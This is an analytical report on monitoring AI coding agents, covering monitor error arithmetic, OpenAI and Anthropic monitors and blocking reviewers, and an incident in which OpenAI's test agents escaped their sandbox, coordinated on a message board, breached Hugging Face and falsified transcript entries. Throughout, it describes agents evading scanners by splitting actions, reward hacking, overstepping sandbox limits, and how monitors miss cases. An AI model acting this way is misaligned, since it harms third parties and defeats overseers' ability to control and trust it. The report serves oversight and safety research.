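Suppose an archive holds 10 million transcripts, of which 100 contain something serious. A monitor catches 90% of the serious cases and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. It flags 90 serious transcripts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 112 is real.

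The operator can pass the flagged transcripts to a second monitor. If it also catches 90%, has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100, and errs independently of the first, 81 real cases and about 100 false ones remain.

| | Serious cases | Harmless transcripts | Share of real cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole archive | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first reading | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
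| After the second reading | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

At 20 minutes per transcript, a person would need about 3,400 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, to check the results of the first reading. The second reading would cut this to 60 hours but miss nine more cases. Because the second monitor reads only one transcript in a thousand, it can be much slower and more expensive than the first.

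The assumed false alarm rate is far lower than those measured so far. At the 5.9% rate reported by Zhang, Yang and Xu, the first reading would flag about 590,000 harmless transcripts, and at the 2.4% reported in *AgentForesight*, about 240,000. Everyday transcripts may well cause fewer false alarms than those from OpenAgentSafety, whose tasks are meant to tempt agents into unsafe actions. But a test set of 68 harmless runs is too small to show that a monitor's rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 harmless transcripts with no false alarms. Harmless transcripts are easy to collect, so an operator could run this test before trusting a monitor with a whole archive.

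The second reading also helps less if both monitors make the same mistakes. Suppose both flag the same innocent actions, such as a developer deleting an old database on purpose, and the second confirms 20% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%. Then 2,000 false alerts remain, and the person checking them needs about four months instead of a week and a half. But if both monitors are good at catching the same real cases, the second will keep more than 81 of the 90.

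Neither reading recovers the ten cases that the first monitor missed, because those cases never reach the second. Random checks are unlikely to help, since a sample of 10,000 unflagged transcripts would have about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. The only practical way to find them is to read the whole archive again with a monitor that misses different cases.

That might be hard to obtain if the monitor and the agent have similar training. A model that treats changing a failing test as normal practice may do it as an agent and approve it as a monitor. Few of these experiments were designed to detect this. In *AgentAudit*, Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) used one of five models to score the transcripts of all five, and they list this as a limitation. Zhang, Yang and Xu used a Claude model to audit transcripts that came partly from an older Claude model, and did not report the auditor's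 results separately for each agent.

Publishing those separate results would be a first check for shared blind spots. If a monitor misses more faults in transcripts from its own model family than in equally difficult ones from other families, it probably shares a blind spot with that family. Until someone has measured this, adding a second monitor from a different developer is a reasonable precaution, but an operator has no basis for treating its errors as independent in the calculation above.

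## Deployed systems: blocking actions and reviewing them afterwards

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described the monitors they run on their agents' real work. These accounts include details that test sets can't provide, such as how many alerts reach a person each week and which runs are not read by any monitor. Almost all of the figures come from the companies themselves, which chose which ones to publish.

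### OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents

OpenAI's staff use coding agents that can reach some of the company's systems and read the code of the safeguards that restrict them. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that reviews these agents' sessions after they end. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the whole conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigns a category and a severity and sends suspicious cases to people.

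OpenAI says that less than 0.1% of this traffic goes unmonitored, mainly traffic from custom or local setups. It reports that the monitor read tens of millions of transcripts in five months, and that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation set off the highest-level alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent that schemes coherently towards its own goal.

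A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the monitor raised one alert per 20,000 transcripts (0.005%), far below the false alarm rates of 2.4% and 5.9% in the experiments. But the thousand excludes any lower-severity alerts, and a monitor that misses a lot also raises few alerts.

OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real work. It reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that nobody had reported. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that outsiders can learn little from this if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. An employee would probably notice a deleted folder, but not a rewritten test in a run that ended with all tests passing. OpenAI also reports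 that the monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but says the test is easier for the monitor than real work.

The monitor has been useful even when it was too late to stop anything. In one case, an agent received an "access denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction, in steps that each looked harmless, before it switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI's staff investigated and found that the wording of their instructions had encouraged the agent. They changed the wording, and similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

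Some readers of OpenAI's account objected that if the latest model started scheming, a monitor built from the same model might decide not to report it. An OpenAI researcher who works on the monitoring agreed that the company has to watch for collusion and measure it, but replied that several monitors, including older models, read each transcript. The researcher added that the strongest model is still the best main monitor because the misbehaviour OpenAI sees is mostly an obsession with completing the task. The extra readings help only if the older models don't share the newest one's blind spots.

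### What Anthropic, Google and Meta disclose

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes its monitoring coverage in more detail than OpenAI does. Two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, review the work of most internal users afterwards. One reads only the agent's output, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the prompt, which contains the conversation so far.

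| Internal traffic | Monitor that reads output only | Monitor that reads prompt and output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most common agent harnesses | All outputs with extended thinking | 25% of exchanges in which the agent acts |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of outputs with extended thinking | 0.2% |
| All traffic | No general sample | 0.02%, plus everything the other monitor flags |

If a run contains ten exchanges in which the agent acts, and Anthropic samples each one independently at a 25% rate, the second monitor has about a 94% chance of reading at least one of them. A sampled exchange from late in the run also includes most of the earlier conversation.

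Anthropic reports that the two monitors flag 1.2% and 1% of the traffic they read, which is too much for people to check. A second stage therefore removes common false alarms and summarises what remains. For the monitor that reads prompts, this stage discards 95% of the flags and sends a researcher about 30 summaries a week. Staff read about 50 transcripts a week in all.

This filtering loses some real cases. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrates on the risks that Anthropic considers most serious. When Anthropic put five transcripts from a staged attack into a day's traffic, the second stage surfaced four, though five transcripts are too few to give a reliable rate. GovAI argues that companies should publish this end-to-end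 detection rate, because a flag doesn't help if a later filter discards it.

In April the system covered neither training runs nor most evaluations, but Anthropic logged all of its reinforcement learning runs and most evaluation runs, so investigators could go back to them. Claude models then gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside evaluations. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, where it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended after-the-fact review to most other internal use of its frontier agents. For evaluations, it has also built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

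Anthropic's description of its after-the-fact monitoring gives no figure for the delay between an action and its review. GovAI asks companies to publish this delay, along with coverage for each type of deployment. It knew of no company other than OpenAI and Anthropic that had published anything about such monitoring, though others may do it without publishing. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic gave non-public information to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for a study that included monitoring.

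### A monitor that can pause a long run

A review that begins when the session ends comes very late if the session lasts for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox (a closed environment that restricts which files and networks an agent can use), but this model often kept trying.

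In one internal evaluation, the model was told to post its results only on Slack. The public benchmark it was working on asked for results as a GitHub pull request, and the model followed the benchmark's instructions. It took an hour to find a weakness in the sandbox, then opened the pull request.

OpenAI points out that many safety controls judge one action at a time, refusing forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. In another run, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. The model then disguised what it was doing so that no single piece matched what the scanner looked for. Each step could pass as acceptable, and only the sequence showed that the model was still pursuing what the scanner had blocked. The model also wrote, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner,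 so a monitor that read the whole run would have found the intention stated explicitly.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer runs, and added a monitor that reads the entire run as it happens. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This approach falls between blocking and after-the-fact review, since the monitor may not stop the action that reveals the misbehavior but can prevent further actions.

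OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rebuilding a small set of the settings in which the model had misbehaved and running the model in them again. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no catch rate.

This replay produced a new transcript, in which the agent could act differently than it did in the original. OpenAI notes that the model won't always attempt the same misaligned action again, partly because of randomness and partly because the rebuilt setting is imperfect. If nothing goes wrong in a replay, the agent may not have attempted anything the safeguards should catch. When a new monitor reads an old transcript, the agent's actions stay the same, so any change in the result comes from the monitor. But an old transcript can't show how the agent would have reacted to being paused. A developer with complete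 logs can use old transcripts to measure what the monitor detects, and replays to test whether the pause works.

One of OpenAI's examples of a low-severity miss looks more serious than that. When its commands kept hanging, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, so it did no harm, but no safeguard had stopped it.

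### Codex: a reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, both offer a form of blocking review in which an AI model replaces the person who approves actions, but neither checks every action.

In Codex, the agent works inside a sandbox and needs approval only for actions that go beyond it, such as contacting a new website or changing files elsewhere. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how OpenAI gives these requests to a separate reviewer agent. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval,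 the user would have faced 720 interruptions instead of three.

According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and results, and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. When the reviewer refuses an action, it gives the agent its reasons and tells it not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the agent's turn. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again.

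Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review should not count as protection against a scheming model. Such a model could make its request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

### Claude Code: a reviewer that doesn't read the agent's reasoning

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a different division. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which in this account ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the first answer is to block, the classifier checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

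The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removes tool results because they may contain prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page or file. A separate program scans the results for injections before the agent reads them. If an agent hands work to a second agent, the classifier checks the assignment first, because it will look to the second agent like an order from the user.

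The quick check wrongly blocked 8.5% of real actions by Anthropic's staff. The second check cut this to 0.4% but also increased the number of dangerous actions let through. Together, the two checks missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

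When Claude Code refuses an action, the agent has to try again, with instructions to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand, and if no user is present, Claude Code ends the process. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer found at least one refusal in about 10% of its session transcripts.

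### How often the blocking reviewers fail

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the decision by comparing auto mode with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

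The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so these figures probably understate how careful a developer would be with her own database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But it reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests, so many of them may not be reading them closely either.

The table gives the published miss rates. It includes results from a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, and from a test reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

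| Reviewer | Dangerous cases | Missed | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% | OpenAI |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections, three categories | 0.7% | OpenAI |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections, all categories | 9.8% | OpenAI |
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of an overeager agent | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
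| Claude Code | 1,053 commands from the study of testers | 11% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% | Machine Heart |

These rates suggest that the reviewers are good at spotting obvious attacks and worse at judging what the user has allowed. They can't be used to rank the two products, because the cases differ. The 81% comes from a secondary report and from scenarios written to be ambiguous, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary work. OpenAI's closest figure to a false-alarm rate is the 0.9% of real requests that Codex's reviewer refused, though some of those refusals may have been correct.

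In one direct comparison, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's auto-review. The reviewer explains little of Claude's result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models without it. Auto-review lowered the success rate more in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded without it. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version, which could change the results.

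### Blocking and after-the-fact review compared

| | Blocking review in Codex and Claude Code | After-the-fact review inside OpenAI and Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay for the agent | A wait at each reviewed action, of unpublished length | None |
| Delay before anyone can respond | None | Up to 30 minutes after the session at OpenAI, unpublished at Anthropic |
| Context | The run so far, without the agent's hidden reasoning | Up to the whole run, with reasoning |
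| Coverage | Selected actions, 7.2% in OpenAI's snapshot | Over 99.9% of coding traffic at OpenAI, full or sampled at Anthropic |
| Interruptions | Some refusals stop the run | None during the run |
| Irreversible acts | Can prevent them | Can only discover them |

The invoice agent's edit to the test changed a file inside the project, so neither Codex nor Claude Code would have sent it for review. Anthropic exempts such edits because people can inspect them later in the project's version history. The pull request might have gone to the reviewer, but the developer had asked for it, and the reviewer checks whether an action is safe and authorised, not whether the work is honest. Reviewing actions afterwards is better suited to catching this kind of fault.

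More context can make a reviewer less accurate. Anthropic's blocking classifier did worse on cases of overeager agents when it could read the agent's messages and the tool results. Very long transcripts also make later review less reliable. On a small set of difficult cases, Anthropic's monitor caught 87%, but only 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless work came first. With another 200,000 tokens afterwards, it caught 32%. Anthropic considers this last test less relevant to its own system, which runs the monitor many times during a transcript, but the test is highly relevant to a firm that plans to read each old transcript once, from start to finish.

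An outside firm may also have less to read than the developers do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic summarises its models' thinking by default and, for Claude Fable 5, has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text written between tool calls. Anthropic does this to make it harder for competitors to train on the output, but as a result a customer's monitor, now or in 2028, may have only a paraphrase of what the agent wrote.

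UK AISI's *Stress-testing asynchronous monitoring of AI coding agents* found that reviewing actions afterwards is much cheaper than holding every action for review but gives weaker guarantees. Codex and Claude Code reduce the cost of blocking by exempting most routine actions. Anthropic says its classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call, and it has stopped charging its subscribers for them.

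Interruptions reduce security when users find ways to avoid them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost any action. Auto mode ignores rules this broad. OpenAI also accepted that its automatic code reviewer would miss somewhat more faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, so that users would not avoid it.

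For irreversible actions, the evidence favours blocking, as the loss model predicts. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request that its long-running model had opened, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries on the benchmark cite it. No harm came of this, but a customer database could have spread the same way. Anthropic calls monitoring after the fact unsuitable where the damage can't be undone.

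Anthropic argues that its monitors don't need to catch every attack that does recoverable damage, because a model that attacks once will probably attack again. If a model has many opportunities and decides independently each time, the chance of exactly one attack is at most about 37%, so the chance of either none or at least two is at least about 63%. But that 63% includes the cases with no attack, so it doesn't mean that a model that attacks once will probably do so again. At the attack rate that makes a single attack most likely, about 58% of the models that attack at all do so only once, which gives the monitor one chance to catch them. The share is higher for models that attack more rarely. Anthropic also makes an exception for a first attack that changes the model's weights or prompts to discourage later ones.

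Operators can use a blocking reviewer and also keep logs for later review. OpenAI (2026) runs auto-review on its own staff's Codex sessions and exports records of prompts, approval decisions and tool results. When its security software flags unusual Codex activity on a computer, an AI agent reads those records to find out what the user asked for and what Codex did. The agent passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the event was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something more serious.

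## Incident reports: what was found by going back to the records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI kept transcripts of the agents' work, including their chains of thought, but took nine days to learn that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers have since reviewed the records. Their reports are unusually detailed evidence of how useful archived transcripts are after an incident.

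The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent was supposed to work in an isolated sandbox, with some safeguards switched off so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. The agents could fetch software packages from a shared store, which ran on a program called Artifactory. They used the store to post messages to one another and later to reach the internet.

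### Three warnings before the break-in

| Date | What came to OpenAI's attention | Who looked at it | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | Activity on the message board, and internet access that the rules didn't allow | An internal team | OpenAI reports no attempt to contain it |
| 27 June | A security alert about a scan of the research network | Incident responders | Traced it to ExploitGym agents and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
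| 5 July | An alert after heavy use by agents had put the store out of action | Incident responders | Found that agents had administrator control; took the store offline and rebuilt it |

OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June. The responders had already found that agents were leaving each other messages and using the store to move through the network, neither of which was part of the test. The alert may still have looked like a sign that the test was working, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe machines.

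On 5 July, staff treated the takeover of the store as a security flaw. They closed the holes they knew about and reported the flaw to the maker of the software. OpenAI believed this had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

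According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board in early July or understand why messages between agents mattered. Yet one of the company's teams had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. More logging wouldn't have solved this problem, because people had already read the relevant records but the information hadn't reached those who could act on it. OpenAI says no single team had the expertise to recognise such behaviour because it doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident.

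OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did, since an earlier response might also have failed. The repairs of 5 and 6 July, for example, held for less than two days.

OpenAI also found older traces that nobody seems to have noticed at the time. An agent first wrote a file of its own to the store on 20 April, and another agent posted the first message, a request for a missing file, on 12 May. The transcripts contained the agents' reasoning about all this, but no monitor was checking them. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding sessions was little help because OpenAI had focused it on coding work rather than training and evaluation runs.

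### How OpenAI learned that the attackers were its own agents

Agents first obtained data from one of Hugging Face's production servers early on 11 July. Over the next two and a half days they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

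On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with the package store. By then agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the responders had no reason to connect this with Hugging Face. They traced the alert to ExploitGym and found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had left in an account with another company. On 20 July they warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after being broken into itself. Hugging Face had also come across the address of OpenAI's package store during its investigation. Willison describes this exchange in a timeline he compiled from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

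Neither company had used its own records to connect the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's transcripts contained the agents' plans to attack Hugging Face, but nobody had searched them. Hugging Face had evidence of the attack but didn't know who was behind it. OpenAI would probably have made the connection on 16 July if it had searched the July transcripts for the name "Hugging Face".

The alert of 19 July also shows how much an agent can do while people investigate. The tool raised it at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that these included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents interfered with the tool. If they had, the record of their later actions might have been unreliable.

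### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face detected the intrusion faster than OpenAI did, even though it had no access to the agents' transcripts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face uses an AI model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security telemetry, and several signals together revealed the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

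Hugging Face's final count was about 17,600 actions by the agent, in roughly 6,280 clusters, between 9 and 13 July. The company said it recovered them from the agent's logs on a code sandbox the agent had used (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The reconstruction therefore depended partly on records that the agent happened to leave on someone else's machine. The true number may be higher, because the count includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

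*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary on noze's company blog, dates 44% of the actions to 11 July. Another 28% took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents first obtained data from a production server. The count therefore includes preparations outside Hugging Face's systems as well as actions inside them.

Hugging Face had to infer the motive from these actions. It concluded that the agent was trying to cheat on its test by stealing the solutions. Investigators who later read the agents' reasoning came to a somewhat different conclusion.

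### OpenAI's audit of millions of earlier runs

After the incident, OpenAI audited the chains of thought, actions and final outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs to find out where the behaviour had come from.

The audit found that several habits had grown stronger while the models were still in training:

- Cheating on tasks became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Usually the agent looked up the answer on a public website or in a project's version history.
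- During one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited the systems around them, particularly when the tools they needed were missing or broken.
- In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

Training had sometimes rewarded this conduct. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which made similar cheating more likely in later runs. Another agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the website had no function for this. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time anyway, and training again rewarded the model in cases like this.

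OpenAI's staff also looked at which test questions had led agents to the message board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI can address this by removing broken tasks or letting agents report that a task can't be done.

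These results support the idea that old transcripts can reveal faults in training. OpenAI could not have counted such cases by month or by training run if it had kept only the final scores, because the successful cheats had scored well. The audit came too late to help Hugging Face, and OpenAI stopped using the main model on 25 July, but OpenAI's later models can benefit from the findings.

The evidence for the trends is weaker. OpenAI's text describes their direction but gives no rates, and its chart of infrastructure probing covers only "some part of training" in one run. OpenAI also says that hindsight improved its ability to recognise these behaviours, which helps in finding more cases but can distort a trend. If the monitor learned to recognise unauthorised messages mainly from the fluent examples of July, it may have missed clumsier ones from early in training, which would exaggerate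 the rise. People could check this by reading a random sample of early and late runs without knowing which were which.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better monitors and how much from prompting them with a better question. OpenAI says it used its latest research techniques, but it also describes the models as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the graders. An older monitor might have found many of the same passages if someone had prompted it to look for them.

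### Would newer safeguards have caught it?

Two of OpenAI's safeguards were not in use during the test. OpenAI says that in "preliminary experiments" on transcripts from the incident, auto-review, the blocking reviewer in Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. It also says that its chain-of-thought monitor, which it now runs on training and evaluation as well, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

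Hindsight affects the auto-review claim mainly because the staff who picked the transcripts knew that each one contained dangerous actions. Auto-review already existed as a product, so OpenAI didn't have to design it around this attack. The staff don't report how many transcripts they tested or how many harmless actions the reviewer would have stopped. It is also unclear which actions they gave it to review. In Codex, auto-review checks only actions that need extra permission, and in May the agents built their first message board with access that OpenAI had given them.

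Flagging most of the dangerous actions may not be enough when many agents share what they learn. If a reviewer stops 90% of attempts (an invented figure) and 50 agents each try once, the reviewer has about a 0.5% chance of stopping all of them, assuming the outcomes are independent. In July, one agent discovered how to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others joined in after a second agent posted the method on the board. But an early refusal or alert might have ended the test before the attack began.

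The claim about the newer monitor is more open to hindsight bias, because OpenAI revised and expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what the attack had looked like. The timing is at least plausible. Agents first got data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so an alert more than a day earlier would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. By then the agents had been on the internet for two days and had a busy message board, and on the morning of 9 July they had broken into a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI doesn't say whether the alert would have come in time to prevent that break-in.

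For an early alert to help, staff would also have had to respond differently. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July came two weeks and six days before the attack on Hugging Face, so another day's notice would have made little difference to people who decided to let the test run. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This change may well matter more than the new monitor. It would have required the responders of 27 June to stop the test, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

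Whether staff keep to the rule depends on how often the monitor is wrong, and OpenAI gives no false alarm rate. An agent in a hacking test often discusses attacks in its reasoning, and most of that discussion is legitimate. OpenAI could test the monitor more fairly by running it on every evaluation transcript from an ordinary week in spring and publishing how many alerts it raised, how many were real, and what it missed.

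OpenAI also ran a new experiment, which let it observe how a model responded to changed conditions, something rereading old transcripts can't show. It reports that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall to less than 1% of its previous level when the model runs with the harness and system prompt that Codex customers get. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested.

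### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

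The first two visits show how misleading a selected set of transcripts can be. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. To test whether this set was complete, the researchers took random messages from the board and looked for the run in which an agent had written each one. They found the runs for only three of 15 messages about the attack. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six, and a larger check suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

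For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the earlier ones. Its staff chose them with a simple search for agents that had used the main board. This time the researchers found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the probable author of six more.

They did not discover that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts until they had this fuller set, which also led them to revise much of their account of how the agents had worked together. A search for known signs of an attack had produced plenty of evidence about the break-in but a poor picture of everything else the agents had been doing.

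The records still had gaps. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its machine had reset, and an unknown share ended too early. Agents had also communicated through other channels. The researchers estimate that their records covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI rebuilt the package store, which erased the earlier messages there. OpenAI says it preserved the old store's data first, but that data fell outside the main period the researchers studied.

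The researchers couldn't rerun the main model in the same situation because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI also didn't publish the exact prompt it had given the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions said clearly that an agent could use only the flaw it had been assigned and would otherwise fail. This makes it hard to blame the prompt for the attack, but one can still blame it for the pressure that impossible tasks created.

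OpenAI chose which dates the team could study, and it could remove non-public information from the team's report. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The researchers took no payment. They acknowledge that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their wording, but they stand by their conclusions. Their task did not include checking OpenAI's own report.

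#### AI readers that made mistakes

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for three people to read in six days. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI supplied for free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Wijk and colleagues describe the AI readers as often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, the AI reader's summary did not make the deception clear.

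About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly auditing itself. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them but can't rule this out. Using a different model for some of the reading would have been a useful check. The researchers believe careful people would have avoided most of the mistakes but could not have finished in time. The figures that required an AI reader to interpret an agent's reasoning are less reliable than the broad findings, such as the existence of the board and the attack, which don't depend on the AI readers' judgement.

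#### What the reasoning added

The AI readers classified the goals of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour. They labeled 97 as seeking information about the test's automated scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or transcripts of other runs. The scorer was the main goal for about 60%, and solutions or transcripts were for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

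Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they got those answers, and they hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how to fool the scorer. Hugging Face's theory that the agents were after solutions was reasonable given the actions it could see, and OpenAI's report describes the motive in much the same way. But the agents' reasoning suggests that stealing solutions was usually the lesser aim.

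OpenAI had no scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Their mistaken belief in an audit may have discouraged this simplest form of cheating, but many put their effort into faking the evidence they expected the auditor to examine. This suggests that announcing an audit may not improve an agent's behaviour, although most of these agents had tasks they couldn't complete honestly.

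The transcripts also show that agents often knew they were going beyond their task. An AI search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human what other agents were doing, but none tried to. Operators can find admissions in agents' reasoning, but they can't count on one agent to report another.

### False entries in an unaltered log

Wijk and colleagues found false tool results or commands in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. In some places the transcript shows output that the recorded command did not produce, and in others it shows a different command from the one the agent ran. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed one word but appears to have printed another. Their search missed at least one case they already knew about, so the true share is probably higher, and they can't rule out subtler falsifications.

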